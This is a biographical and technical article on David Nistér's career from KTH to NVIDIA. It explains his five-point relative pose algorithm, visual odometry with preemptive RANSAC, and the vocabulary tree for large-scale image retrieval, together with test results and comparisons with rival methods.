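# David Nistér: from computer vision research to autonomous driving at NVIDIA

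## Education and posts, from KTH to NVIDIA

David Nistér is a computer vision researcher and engineer who moved from academic work on camera geometry to software for self-driving cars. He earned his doctorate in Stockholm and worked at the Sarnoff Corporation in New Jersey and at the University of Kentucky before joining Microsoft, then Tesla, then NVIDIA. In 2019, NVIDIA called him its vice president of autonomous driving software. Researchers know him mainly for three pieces of work from 2003 to 2006: the five-point algorithm, which computes how a camera moved between two pictures; visual odometry, which tracks a vehicle's movement from its video; and the vocabulary tree, an index for finding a picture in a large collection. At NVIDIA he worked on the Safety Force Field, a method for keeping automated vehicles out of collisions.

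Much of this work goes back to the problem of recovering a camera's movement and a scene's shape from images alone. A single photograph loses depth, but two photographs taken from different places contain it indirectly, because near objects shift more between them than distant ones. Software first looks for feature points, distinctive spots such as the corner of a window that it can find again in another image. Two image positions that show the same point in the world, one in each picture, are called a point correspondence. A handful of correspondences is enough to compute the relative pose of the two cameras, meaning the rotation between them and the direction of movement from one to the other. The software then extends a line of sight from each camera through its image of a point, and the lines meet at the point's position in space. The task is easier with a calibrated camera, one whose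 internal properties, such as focal length, are known in advance. Even then, images alone never reveal the overall scale, as Nistér noted in 2003 in *An Efficient Solution to the Five-Point Relative Pose Problem*. A doll's house filmed from close by and a real house filmed from further away can produce the same pictures.

### Stockholm: the thesis and the Ericsson patents

Nistér's doctoral thesis at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, dates from March 2001. *Automatic Dense Reconstruction from Uncalibrated Video Sequences* describes a system that builds a three-dimensional model of a scene from handheld video without human help. The thesis deals with the harder case of an uncalibrated camera, so the system estimates the camera's internal properties as well as its pose for each image.

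The difficulty shows in the standard formula for a camera. A world point Q lands at the image point q according to

q ~ K [R | t] Q

where R is the camera's rotation, t fixes its position, K is a 3 by 3 matrix of internal properties and the sign ~ means "equal up to scale". If K is unknown, a whole family of distorted worlds fits the images as well as the true one does, including worlds in which parallel walls converge. Auto-calibration is the step that removes the distortion by working out K from the images themselves, usually with the help of some mild assumption about the camera, such as square pixels.

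"Dense" in the title means that the model covers whole surfaces, whereas feature points alone would give a sparse set of dots. Nistér set out the steps in *Recognition and 3D Reconstruction from Video*, for a tutorial in September 2006. The software detects features, matches them from frame to frame, and solves for the camera's motion and the positions of the matched points. It then estimates a depth map for each view, giving a distance for every pixel. One way to choose the map is to minimise the sum of two penalties, one for supposedly matching pixels that look different across views and one for abrupt jumps in depth between neighbouring pixels. Separate depth maps of one scene disagree, so the software takes medians across them to resolve the conflicts. Finally, it joins the result into a surface of triangles and lays the video's colours over it.

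Nistér described the main contribution of his thesis as the complete system and its use on ordinary, flawed footage. He also claimed advances in three components: coping with uneven amounts of motion between frames, auto-calibration, and dense reconstruction from a large number of images. The intended uses ranged from letting amateur photographers make models of the world to inserting artificial objects into film, which then required expensive manual work. Another was augmented reality, which overlays artificial objects on a person's view of the world and which he called "quite futuristic".

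His patents with Ericsson, the Swedish telecommunications company, overlap with this research. Patent Leaderboard's *David Nister*, a page in an index of US patents, gives their total as six. It does not show which company owns each patent, but three of the early titles closely match the three component advances in the thesis. One, with Torbjörn Einarsson, concerns frame decimation, which discards video frames that add too little new information. Another covers the median fusion of depth maps. The third concerns calibration using cheirality, the requirement that every reconstructed point lie in front of the cameras that recorded it. Two more early patents, both with Charilaos Christopoulos, concern the compression of still images, which suggests that Nistér's work for the company went beyond the thesis. He probably did at least part of his doctoral research at Ericsson or with its support,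 but the patents do not give his job title or dates of employment.

A patent can trail the work behind it by several years. ML Anthology's *Nistér, David*, a list of his conference papers, includes one from 2001 on calibration "with robust use of cheirality". The patent with that phrase in its title was granted in January 2008, after Nistér had changed employers at least once and probably three times.

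### Sarnoff and the University of Kentucky

By 2003 Nistér was at the Sarnoff Corporation, a research company in Princeton, New Jersey, which he gave as his address on the five-point paper. He prepared the paper within a robotics consortium sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory. The longer journal version, Nistér (2004), still listed him at Sarnoff when it appeared in June 2004, but journals can take a year or more to print a paper, so he may have left by then. His rank there is unclear from these papers. He arrived sometime between his thesis of March 2001 and the 2003 conference, and the available evidence doesn't give a closer date.

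Patent Leaderboard counts three patents under Sarnoff, and the early titles include one on aligning video to three-dimensional point clouds and two on finding a camera's pose. It also counts one under L-3 Communications, an American defence contractor, probably for a surveillance system with about eight inventors. That patent doesn't establish that Nistér worked for L-3, because companies buy and sell patents and the owner at the time of grant may not have employed the inventor.

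Nistér's next known post was at the University of Kentucky in Lexington. *Scalable Recognition with a Vocabulary Tree*, his 2006 paper with Stewénius, lists their affiliations as the university's Center for Visualization and Virtual Environments and its computer science department. It also acknowledges a grant from the US National Science Foundation's CAREER programme (award IIS-0545920), which supports university teachers early in their careers. The grant suggests that he held a regular faculty post, most probably an assistant professorship, though neither the paper nor his tutorial slides from that September give his title. The slides include a Kentucky web address and are the latest dated evidence of him there.

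Nistér published the most between 2005 and 2007. Fifteen of his 25 conference papers in ML Anthology, which run from 2000 to 2010, appeared in those years, and he wrote ten of those fifteen with Henrik Stewénius. He also returned to the subject of his thesis on a larger scale, working with Marc Pollefeys and many others to model city streets from the video of eight cameras. He presented the project in the 2006 tutorial. The team found that simple depth estimates from many images, combined afterwards, gave better results than elaborate estimates from a few. Graphics chips made this practical, since one depth calculation took 3.2 seconds on an Intel Xeon processor and 70 milliseconds on an NVIDIA graphics card.

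### Microsoft

*Linear Time Maximally Stable Extremal Regions* (Nistér and Stewénius, 2008) presented a faster way to find a kind of image region that stays recognisable when the viewpoint changes. Its first page lists Nistér at Microsoft Live Labs, one of the company's research groups, and Stewénius at Google Switzerland. Nistér therefore moved to Microsoft between September 2006 and 2008.

Nistér published few papers after that. ML Anthology lists one more, from 2010, and patents are the main source on his work in the following years. Patent Leaderboard lists 23 Microsoft patents with him as an inventor. About half concern eye tracking: finding the pupil, handling glare from spectacles, calibrating the system to a person's gaze, and typing with the eyes. One, with Georg Klein, is for a near-eye display, a screen worn just in front of the eye. Others deal with reading text in live video,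 indexing images by place, and detecting objects with a pair of cameras.

This fits the one description of his post at the company. Teslarati's 2017 article *NVIDIA scoops up Tesla Vice President of Autopilot David Nistér* reports that he led the augmented reality group at Bing Mobile, the phone side of Microsoft's search engine. Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, gives no source or dates for this. The patents don't give his job title, but they do confirm that he worked on the cameras and displays that such a group would need.

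The patents' dates are a poor guide to where Nistér was working. Only four of the 23 were granted before he joined Tesla in April 2015. The other nineteen were granted while he was working for Tesla or NVIDIA, the last of them in March 2020. Some of the delay comes from the patent office, and some from companies' habit of filing further applications on an old invention. For example, Microsoft received a patent called "Gaze detection calibration" in August 2017 and another with the same title and inventors in April 2019.

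### Tesla Vision and the departure in 2017

Teslarati gives the month of Nistér's move to Tesla, while The Information, a technology news outlet, gives only the year, 2015. The sources differ more over the scope of his job. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, gave his title as Vice President of Autopilot Vision and credited him with leading the development of Tesla Vision, the software that interpreted camera images for Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. Teslarati put him in charge of Autopilot 2.0 as a whole, which is probably an overstatement, since by Electrek's account Autopilot also had a program director, Sterling Anderson, and a separate head of software, Jinnah Hosein, who was filling in from SpaceX. The Information called Nistér "a top member of the team", which fits the narrower title.

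In the months before Nistér left Tesla, Anderson departed for a self-driving startup. Tesla sued Anderson over trade secrets and the recruitment of its engineers. In January 2017 Tesla hired Chris Lattner from Apple, where he had created the Swift programming language, to lead the Autopilot software team, which included Tesla Vision. A few months later The Information was the first to report that Nistér had gone to NVIDIA, which supplied the Drive PX 2 computer that ran Tesla Vision.

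A Tesla spokesperson told Electrek that when Lattner arrived, Nistér "was moved to a different role and didn't see a path forward at Tesla". The company thanked him for his contributions and wished him well, but did not name the new role or explain the change. Tesla can be trusted on the reassignment, which was its own decision, but its account of why he left is less reliable because it had just lost a senior engineer to a supplier and had an interest in how the departure looked. None of the three news reports quotes Nistér. The sequence of events makes Tesla's explanation believable, though it is also possible that NVIDIA simply made a better offer.

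### NVIDIA

The Information also reported, citing an unnamed person familiar with the hiring, that Nistér would develop software to help NVIDIA's customers make high-definition maps. These maps record lane markings, traffic signs and other road features to within centimetres, so that a vehicle can compare them with what its sensors detect. Electrek and Teslarati repeated the claim and credited The Information, so all three reports rest on the same unnamed person.

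Two years later, on 18 March 2019, NVIDIA (2019) announced the Safety Force Field and quoted Nistér with a much broader title, "vice president of Autonomous Driving Software". NVIDIA is the best authority on its own executives' titles, so the announcement establishes his title on that date, but not when he received it or how many people reported to him. The earlier report could still be right. Three of his recent NVIDIA patents concern making maps from sensor data, and the anonymous source may have known about one part of a larger job, or the job may have grown after he arrived.

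His position since then is harder to establish. NVIDIA's *Research Areas* includes a 2024 paper with Nistér among its twelve authors. The most recent dated evidence is a patent of 2 December 2025 on preparing training data for self-driving cars' neural networks, one of 75 that Patent Leaderboard counts under NVIDIA. Given the gaps at Ericsson and Microsoft, that patent may well rest on work from years earlier, and it would have been granted whether or not he was still at the company. The 2024 paper is somewhat better evidence because research papers usually follow the work more closely, but an author can leave before a paper appears.

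Xinzhou Wu now leads autonomous driving at NVIDIA. Hawkins interviewed him as its head in *Nvidia’s head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*, and the interview *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026) introduces him as head of automotive. In July 2026, Taibo's *Former Vice President of Qualcomm Autonomous Driving Engineering to Join NVIDIA* (2026) reported on an internal letter about changes in Wu's team. Dheeraj Ahuja was joining from Qualcomm, and Sarah Tariq, a vice president of autonomous driving software who had been responsible for mass-production projects, was leaving. NVIDIA gave Nistér the same title as Tariq's in 2019, so she may have succeeded him, but large companies often have several vice presidents in one field, and Taibo does not mention him. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether Nistér still works at NVIDIA, and in what post.

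## Working out a camera's motion from images: the five-point algorithm and visual odometry

The paper Nistér wrote at Sarnoff in 2003 deals with how many matched points in two pictures of the same scene are needed to fix the relative pose of the cameras. Photogrammetrists, who take measurements from photographs, had studied this question long before computer vision existed. For calibrated cameras the answer is five, because relative pose has five unknowns, three for the rotation and two for the direction of movement, and each matched point supplies one equation.

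These five equations in five unknowns have several solutions. In 1913 Erwin Kruppa proved that there are at most eleven, but his method required finding every intersection of two sixth-degree curves, which made it useless for numerical work. *An Algorithmic Solution to the Five-Point Pose Problem* (2011) credits Demazure, Faugeras and Maybank, and Heyden and Sparr with showing that there are exactly ten, counting solutions with complex numbers, which do not correspond to any real camera motion.

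Practical methods came late. In 1996 Johan Philip reduced the problem to a thirteenth-degree polynomial, whose roots include the ten solutions and some that must be discarded. Bill Triggs published another method in 2000, which built a 60 by 60 matrix and reduced it to 20 by 20. Nistér refined Philip's derivation to produce a tenth-degree polynomial directly, with no extra roots.

### From five points to ten roots

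The algorithm looks for the essential matrix, a 3 by 3 matrix E that encodes the relative pose. Its definition is E = [t]× R, where R is the rotation, t is the direction of movement and [t]× is the matrix that turns any vector into its cross product with t. If a point in the world appears at q in the first image and at q′ in the second, then

q′ᵀ E q = 0

Geometrically, the two lines of sight to the point and the line joining the cameras all lie in one plane.

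The images supply q and q′, so the equation is linear in the nine entries of E. Five correspondences give five such equations, which is too few to fix nine entries. They leave a four-dimensional family of candidates, and standard linear algebra finds four matrices X, Y, Z and W that span it:

E = xX + yY + zZ + wW

The overall scale of E has no meaning, so Nistér sets w = 1. Three unknown numbers remain.

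Most members of this family are not essential matrices. A true essential matrix has one singular value of zero and two that are equal (singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main directions). The same requirement can take the form of an equation:

E Eᵀ E − ½ trace(E Eᵀ) E = 0

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The left side is a 3 by 3 matrix, so this is nine equations, each cubic in x, y and z.

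A cubic in three unknowns can contain twenty different products, from x³ down to the constant 1. The algorithm treats each product as if it were a separate unknown and eliminates as many as it can with ordinary row operations. After some further combining it has five equations of the form

a(z) xy + b(z) x + c(z) y + d(z) = 0

in which a, b, c and d are polynomials in z alone. Any four of these equations amount to a 4 by 4 matrix multiplying the vector (xy, x, y, 1) to give zero. The vector itself cannot be zero, since its last entry is 1, so the determinant of the matrix must be. Nistér takes two such determinants, both polynomials of eleventh degree in z, and combines them so that the z¹¹ terms cancel. The result has degree ten.

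Only the real roots of this polynomial can correspond to camera motions. To find them, Nistér uses a Sturm sequence, a chain of polynomials derived from the original one. Comparing the number of sign changes along the chain at the two ends of an interval gives the number of real roots inside it. Once the software has isolated a root in an interval, it halves the interval thirty times, which narrows it about a billionfold. Each root z then gives x and y, and the three values together give an essential matrix.

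Each essential matrix still fits four arrangements of the two cameras, because the direction of movement can be reversed and one camera can be turned by 180 degrees around the line joining them. In three of the four, a visible point would lie behind at least one camera. The algorithm therefore computes the position of a single point and keeps the arrangement that puts it in front of both cameras.

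### The tests of 2003

Nistér first tested the algorithm's numerical accuracy. Across 100,000 random cases, the median error in the essential matrix was 1.39 × 10⁻¹⁰, and when all the points lay on one plane it was only slightly larger, at 1.76 × 10⁻¹⁰. These figures measure only rounding error. In real pictures, the errors in locating the feature points are far larger, and he pointed out that they affect every exact five-point method equally. One such method can therefore improve on another only in speed and numerical stability.

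The polynomial had 4.55 real roots on average. In ten million further trials, an average of 2.74 candidate motions per set of five points remained after testing whether the points were in front of the cameras. Two of those trials had ten different physically possible solutions, so the bound of ten cannot be lowered even if only physically possible solutions are counted.

A two-view calculation took about 121 microseconds on a 550 MHz computer, a modest machine even then. The full system, which also found and matched feature points and reconstructed the scene, processed 26 frames of video per second on a 2.4 GHz machine.

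Some of the other results are pictures of reconstructions, without error figures. In one, the camera had filmed a stone on a turntable, and the estimated path closed into a circle although the software had no information that it should. Nistér then repeated the calculation with wrong focal lengths, from a twentieth to three times the correct value. The reconstruction unfolded when the value was too small, so the method depends on a reasonable calibration. Approximate values still gave good reconstructions for several other sequences, including three filmed from a vehicle.

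Known calibration matters most when the scene is flat, as a house front or a stretch of road nearly is. Two views of a plane give no information about the cameras' internal properties, because any choice of those properties fits the images for some arrangement of the cameras and the plane. Methods for uncalibrated cameras therefore fail, since they have a continuous range of possible solutions. With calibrated cameras there are at most two, and a third view generally determines which is right. Nistér's example was a film of a farmhouse in which a single wall fills the picture for long stretches. The reconstruction succeeded without any step to detect the wall. His main practical argument for the calibrated approach was that software that switches between a "flat" model and a general one has trouble with scenes that are almost flat, where neither fits well.

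### RANSAC and the advantage of small samples

Automatic matching makes many mistakes because one window looks much like the next and a passing car moves independently of the scene. A single false correspondence among the five can ruin the estimate, so Nistér designed the algorithm to run inside RANSAC (random sample consensus), which Martin Fischler and Robert Bolles introduced in 1981. The software draws five correspondences at random, computes the possible motions, and counts how many of the remaining correspondences agree with each. It repeats this many times, keeps the motion with the most support, and refines it using more of the data.

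The number of draws depends heavily on the size of the sample. Fraundorfer and Scaramuzza (2012), in *Visual Odometry Part II*, give the standard formula:

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − (1 − ε)ˢ)

where s is the number of correspondences in a sample, ε is the share that are false, and p is the wanted probability of drawing at least one sample with no false ones in it. Suppose that half the correspondences are false. Five random ones are then all correct with probability 1/32, and the chance that N draws in a row all fail is (31/32) to the power N. To push that below 1% takes 146 draws. Samples of seven, the minimum for one of the uncalibrated methods, need 588, and samples of eight need 1,177. The gap widens quickly as the data get worse. With 70% of the correspondences false, samples of five need about 1,900 draws and samples of eight about 70,000.

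The comparison slightly overstates the five-point method's advantage. A sample of eight gives one candidate motion, while a sample of five gives 2.74 on average, so 146 draws produce about 400 candidates to check. The five-point method therefore needs eight times fewer draws than the eight-point method, but only roughly three times fewer checks. Fraundorfer and Scaramuzza also note that five correct but imprecise correspondences give an imprecise motion, and that using more points averages the errors out. They recommend larger samples when the data are noisy and time is not short. They add that many practical systems multiply the number of draws by ten for safety.

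Software on a moving vehicle has little time, and the usual procedure spends much of it scoring bad candidates because it checks each one against all the correspondences before turning to the next. Nistér (2003), in *Preemptive RANSAC for Live Structure and Motion Estimation*, reorganised the work so that the software can drop weak candidates early. One way is to generate all the candidates first, score them on the same small batch of correspondences, discard the worse half, and repeat with the survivors on the next batch. With 400 candidates and 1,000 correspondences in batches of 100, full scoring takes 400,000 comparisons and this scheme takes about 80,000. However, a good candidate may score badly on an early batch and be discarded. Fraundorfer and Scaramuzza call preemptive RANSAC the most popular of the faster variants, because the designer can fix the number of iterations, and therefore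 the time spent on each frame, in advance.

### Visual odometry

*Visual Odometry* (Nistér, Naroditsky and Bergen, 2004) describes a system that estimates a vehicle's motion from its cameras, whereas an ordinary odometer measures distance by counting the turns of a wheel. The system worked in real time with either a single camera or a stereo head (a pair of cameras fixed side by side), and it needed no prior knowledge of the scene or the motion. It detected feature points afresh in every frame, matched them between successive frames and linked the matches into tracks. Earlier systems mostly picked points in one image and searched for them nearby in the next, which copes less well with large movements. The system also divided the image into a grid and adjusted the detector in each cell so that the points did not all cluster in one well-textured area.

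With one camera, the system begins with the five-point algorithm and preemptive RANSAC, which give the relative poses of a few frames. It uses these poses to compute the positions of the tracked points in space. Finding the pose of each new frame is then easier, because three points with known positions narrow a calibrated camera's pose to a few possibilities, and further points identify the right one. From time to time the system starts again with the five-point algorithm. It then has to match the scale of the new reconstruction to that of the old, because overall scale can't be determined from the images.

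A stereo head avoids the difficulty because the distance between its two cameras is known. Every stereo pair therefore gives points in space at true scale, and the three-point method can compute the head's motion from them. Trials with a stereo head are evidence for the tracking, the preemptive RANSAC and the system as a whole, but they provide little evidence for Nistér's best-known algorithm, the five-point algorithm, because this scheme does not use it.

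All such systems drift because each pose builds on the one before it, so small errors accumulate. An error in heading is especially damaging because it sends all later movement off at an angle. Jiang, Klette and Wang describe the 2004 system's remedy, the "firewall", in *Modeling of Unbounded Long-Range Drift in Visual Odometry*. At intervals, the software stops using observations from before a certain frame and recomputes the points in space. Earlier poses still determine where the next stretch of the path begins and which way it faces, but old errors in the positions of points can no longer distort the new estimates. A firewall therefore slows the growth of error but cannot remove error already in the path.

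### The vehicle trials

The team compared the system's estimates with differential GPS, which uses a fixed reference station to correct satellite positioning signals. The table below shows the results for three outdoor runs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues. The last column gives each percentage as a distance.

| Length of run | Error | Equivalent distance |
|---|---|---|
| 185.88 m | 1.07% | 2.0 m |
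| 266.16 m | 4.86% | 12.9 m |
| 365.96 m | 1.63% | 6.0 m |

These figures are second-hand, and Jiang and colleagues do not say whether the percentages refer to the vehicle's final position or to the total length of its path. This matters because a path can have the right length and still end in the wrong place. The middle run was also much worse than the longer one after it, so three runs are too few for a reliable average.

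Jiang and colleagues object to describing drift with a single percentage. Drift is partly random, and errors in opposite directions sometimes cancel, so the same program can give quite different results on repeated runs over the same data. Drift also tends to grow faster than the distance travelled. In their experiments with a basic stereo method, it grew roughly as the distance to the power 1.2. At that rate, a system with a 1% error after 200 metres would have about 1.6% after two kilometres.

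The journal version, *Visual odometry for ground vehicle applications* (Nistér, Naroditsky and Bergen, 2006), appeared two years later. It concentrates on a stereo head mounted on an autonomous ground vehicle and includes examples of paths estimated in real time over distances of 600 metres. Nistér and his co-authors had also applied the method to video from aircraft, cars and handheld cameras. The three also applied for a US patent, and their application, *Method and apparatus for visual odometry* (2007), again covers both a single video camera and a stereo head.

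### The name and the precursors

Fraundorfer and Scaramuzza write that Nistér popularised the term "visual odometry", and they cite two earlier uses, in a 1996 paper on how honeybees navigate and a 2001 paper on planetary rovers. The 2004 paper by Nistér and his co-authors introduces its subject as "what we call visual odometry", which can suggest that they coined the term. Corke, Strelow and Singh also used it in 2004, in *Omnidirectional Visual Odometry for a Planetary Rover*, which compared two methods on 2,000 images from a field experiment in the Atacama desert.

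The technique is much older than the paper. Hans Moravec worked on estimating a robot's motion with cameras for his 1980 Stanford thesis. By 1987 Larry Matthies and Steven Shafer had reduced the error to 2% of the distance, though over only 5.5 metres. NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity used visual odometry on Mars from January 2004, before Nistér's conference paper came out. Each step took up to three minutes on their 20 MHz processors, and the rovers used the technique mainly on slopes and near obstacles, where slipping wheels made ordinary odometry unreliable. Nistér, Naroditsky and Bergen added a system that kept up with live video over hundreds of metres, tolerated large numbers of false matches, and could work with one camera.

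### Later solvers and learned methods

Nistér helped to improve on his own algorithm. In *Recent Developments on Direct Relative Orientation* (2006), Stewenius, Engels and Nistér used a Gröbner basis, a systematic way of rewriting polynomial equations so they become easy to solve. Their method finds x, y and z together, without first reducing the problem to one polynomial in z. *5 pt relative*, an online list of solvers with code, includes another 2006 solver by Li and Hartley, and 2008 work by Kukelova, Bujnak and Pajdla, who also wrote a program that automatically generates solvers for problems of this type. The 2011 solver in *An Algorithmic Solution to the Five-Point Pose Problem* starts from a different description of the rotation. All of these methods solve the same equations, so they should find the same motions from the same five points, apart from rounding.

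Using additional information reduced the number of draws further. Naroditsky, Zhou and colleagues (2012), in *Two Efficient Solutions for Visual Odometry Using Directional Correspondence*, replaced two of the five points with one known direction. On a phone or robot, this can be the direction of gravity, which an inertial sensor supplies. With half the correspondences false, samples of three need 35 draws, compared with 146 for samples of five. For a wheeled vehicle moving along a circular arc on flat ground, Fraundorfer and Scaramuzza need only one correspondence per sample and seven draws. The five-point method is still the right choice for a calibrated camera with unrestricted movement and no other sensor.

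Accuracy over long distances improved too. In *Large-Scale Visual Odometry for Rough Terrain*, Konolige, Agrawal and Sola (2010) reported an error of less than 10 metres over 10 kilometres off-road, or 0.1%. They used inertial sensors as well as cameras and repeatedly adjusted recent poses and points together, so better image processing alone does not explain the gain over 2004.

Researchers can compare today's methods on a public leaderboard, cvlibs' *Visual Odometry / SLAM Evaluation 2012* (2012), which was still online in April 2026. It averages the errors over all stretches of 100 to 800 metres in its test drives, which largely avoids the problem with judging a system by its final position. But it ranks complete systems, some of which use laser scanners, so a high rank doesn't show how good a system's pose solver is.

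Some neural networks find and match feature points, which RANSAC with Nistér's five-point solver can then use to estimate the camera's motion. Better matches mean RANSAC needs fewer draws. Other networks output the camera poses directly from the images, with no separate solver. These are real competitors to geometric solvers, especially where there is little texture and few points to match. It is unclear how far they had replaced geometric solvers in working vehicles and robots by late 2026. An explicit solver still has a practical advantage because an engineer can check its answer against the equation for each correspondence and see which matches disagree.

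## Finding one image among a million: the vocabulary tree

Visual odometry matches each video frame only with its neighbours. Finding another picture of the same object in a large collection is harder, because the match could be anywhere. Comparing the new picture with every stored one soon takes too long, and the image features take up a lot of space. Schindler, Brown and Szeliski (2007), in *City-Scale Location Recognition*, put the features of 30,000 street photographs at about 12 gigabytes. In 2006, Nistér and Henrik Stewénius, both then at the University of Kentucky, published a method called the vocabulary tree, which reduces each feature to a single whole number that the software can look up in an index.

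### Searching pictures as if they were text

The idea of such an index came from Josef Sivic and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford. Their 2003 paper, *Video Google*, applied the methods of text search to feature films. Their software picks out distinctive regions in a frame and computes David Lowe's SIFT descriptor for each, a list of 128 numbers that summarises how the brightness changes across the region. SIFT tolerates small errors in locating the region.

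Text search needs words, but descriptors vary continuously. Sivic and Zisserman therefore grouped about 200,000 descriptors by k-means clustering, which places k centres among the data, assigns each descriptor to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps. Each resulting group is a visual word, and the software treats all the descriptors in it as the same symbol. An inverted file lists the images that contain each word, much as a book's index lists page numbers, so a search reads only the lists for the words in the query.

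They tested this on 164 frames of *Run Lola Run* that showed 19 places. For 17 of the places, the software ranked all the matching frames first, and using words was no less accurate than matching the descriptors directly. But their vocabulary had only about 16,000 words, and they searched only a few thousand frames. Nistér and Stewénius pointed out that with 10,000 words in the vocabulary and 1,000 in each image, a query has to go through about a tenth of the database. With a million words, it would go through about a thousandth. But if the vocabulary were flat, the software would have to compare every new descriptor with a million centres to find its word.

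### Building and using the tree

The tree avoids most of those comparisons. Training begins with k-means on a large set of descriptors, with a small k such as ten. The software then repeats k-means inside each group until the tree has a chosen number of levels, L. The k^L groups at the bottom, called leaves, are the visual words.

The software compares a new descriptor with the ten centres at the top of the tree, follows the closest, compares the descriptor with the ten centres below that one, and so on down the tree's six levels. It therefore needs only 60 comparisons to choose among a million words. The tree has 1,111,110 centres of 128 bytes each, which take up about 142 million bytes, close to the 143 MB that Nistér and Stewénius reported.

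Some words say more about an image than others. Each node i of the tree has the weight

wᵢ = ln(N / Nᵢ)

where N is the number of images in the database and Nᵢ the number with at least one descriptor whose path runs through that node. A word that occurs in every image has weight zero. In a database of a million images, one that occurs in only a hundred has weight 9.2. If nᵢ descriptors of the query and mᵢ descriptors of a database image pass through node i, the two images become lists of numbers with entries

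qᵢ = nᵢwᵢ and dᵢ = mᵢwᵢ

and the score is the normalised difference between the lists:

s(q, d) = ‖ q/‖q‖ − d/‖d‖ ‖

A low score means similar images. Dividing by ‖q‖ and ‖d‖, the sizes of the lists, keeps an image with many descriptors from having an unfair advantage. The L2 norm measures size in the usual geometric way, as the square root of the sum of squares, while the L1 norm simply adds up the absolute values. With L1, and with both lists already scaled to size one, the score works out as

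s = 2 − 2 Σ min(qᵢ, dᵢ)

The score is zero for identical lists and 2 for images with no words in common. Only shared words contribute to the sum, so the software can compute every score from the inverted files and skip images that share no words with the query.

### Where the improvement came from

Nistér and Stewénius photographed objects and places four times each, from different angles and in different light, and had 6,376 images when they wrote the paper. Each image served in turn as the query, and the main measure was the percentage of the other three images in its group that ranked at the top of the results. They used a subset of about 1,400 images to compare the tree with slower, flat vocabularies. The table gives six of their 23 settings, all using the weights above and scoring only on the leaves.

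| Vocabulary | Words | Norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (the setting of Sivic and Zisserman) | 10,000 | L2 | 76.0% |
| Flat | 10,000 | L1 | 86.0% |
| Tree | 10,000 | L2 | 74.4% |
| Tree | 10,000 | L1 | 80.9% |
| Tree | 1,000,000 | L2 | 87.9% |
| Tree | 1,000,000 | L1 | 90.6% |

Changing the norm raised the score of the flat vocabulary, which has no tree, by ten points. A likely reason is that L2 multiplies the counts of a shared word, so a pattern that repeats in both pictures can outweigh everything else. Zheng, Yang and Tian (2016) call this problem "burstiness" in their survey, *SIFT Meets CNN*.

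At 10,000 words, the tree did worse than the flat vocabulary with either norm. But the tree made a vocabulary of a million words practical, and the larger vocabulary more than made up for the loss. The tree's share of the total 14.6-point gain depends on the order of the changes. The large tree adds 4.6 points if it is introduced after the norm changes and 11.9 if it is introduced before, in which case the norm adds only 2.7.

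The design allows scoring at several levels of the tree, but the best setting in the same table used only the leaves, and scoring on three or four levels gave 89.9%. The weights mattered little once the vocabulary was large. Without them, the million-word tree still scored 90.2%, whereas the flat vocabulary with the L2 norm fell from 76.0% to 70.1%.

### A million images

A search of 50,000 images took 25 milliseconds. Extracting the features from the query image took about 200 milliseconds, so the search was no longer the slow part. A method in their 2008 paper on image regions later sped up part of the extraction. For a live demonstration, they loaded 40,000 CD covers onto a laptop with a camera. When someone held up a CD, the program displayed the matching cover and, for some CDs, played the music. It worked even if a hand hid part of the cover or light reflected off it.

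Nistér and Stewénius trained the tree beforehand on unrelated video, so they could add new images at about five per second without rebuilding it. They planned to use this for robots that map their surroundings while moving. A robot that recognises a place it has visited can correct the drift that visual odometry alone cannot remove.

In the largest test they mixed the 6,376 photographs with every frame of seven feature films, about a million images in all. Building the database took two and a half days, and each query took about one second on a machine with 8 GB of memory. They had no record of which film frames showed the same thing, so they could measure only how well the system still found the photographs. The test was also somewhat easier than the number of images suggests, because successive film frames are nearly identical.

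The system worked well on rigid objects with plenty of detail, such as books and buildings. It matched a photograph of the Colosseum to a short clip from *The Bourne Identity*. It was less reliable on faces, and Nistér and Stewénius called their one successful example "a lucky shot".

They also left out any check that the matching words had the same arrangement in both pictures, which Sivic and Zisserman had found crucial. They agreed that such a check would improve the results, but with two billion images, the program would have to fetch each candidate from a random place on disk, at about 100 per second. The first search therefore had to put the right images at the top by itself.

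### Rivals and later tests

Schindler, Brown and Szeliski used a vocabulary tree to work out where in a city someone had taken a photograph. Their database came from a vehicle that had driven 20 kilometres of streets, and their 278 queries came from a handheld camera more than a year later, after shops had changed their signs. The best match lay within 10 metres of the true position for just over 70% of the queries. That figure probably applies to a database of 3,000 images, because accuracy fell as they enlarged it to 30,000.

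Schindler and colleagues changed the method in two ways. First, they followed several branches at each level instead of only the closest. With 40 paths, a search of the million-word tree takes 2,010 comparisons, compared with 60 in the original method. Nistér and Stewénius had found that trees with more branches per node gave somewhat better results, but Schindler and colleagues argued that much of this improvement came from the extra comparisons and little from a better tree. Second, they trained the tree on the most distinctive features of the city itself, which slowed the loss of accuracy as the database grew. They concluded that each city needs its own tree, whereas the 2006 paper had argued for a general one. They are probably right for a fixed collection, but a general tree remains more practical when new images keep arriving.

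A more serious challenge came the same year from Oxford, where Philbin, Chum and colleagues (2007) showed in *Object retrieval with large vocabularies and fast spatial matching* that a flat vocabulary of a million words was practical after all. Their approximate k-means finds the centre nearest to each descriptor with eight randomised search trees, which divide up the centres in different ways. A descriptor close to a boundary in one tree is usually well inside a region in another, so errors are rare. Computing time grows with vocabulary size at the same rate as for the vocabulary tree.

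By then the Kentucky benchmark had grown to 10,200 images, and programs were usually scored by how many of a group's four images they placed in the top four results, on average. A program that finds only the query itself scores 1. Approximate k-means scored 3.45 and the vocabulary tree 3.29, which means they found about 82% and 76% of the other three images. On 5,062 photographs of Oxford the gap was much wider, 0.618 against 0.439 in mean average precision, which is 1 when every correct image comes first. Philbin and colleagues suspected bad splits near the top of the tree. Two slightly different descriptors of the same spot can take different branches at the first level, and they then always end up as different words. The 2006 results had already suggested this problem, since the tree did worse than the flat vocabulary when both had 10,000 words.

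Philbin and colleagues also tested the geometric check that the Kentucky system omitted. It raised their score from 0.618 to 0.647 on the Oxford photographs, and from 0.393 to 0.465 after they added more than a million other images.

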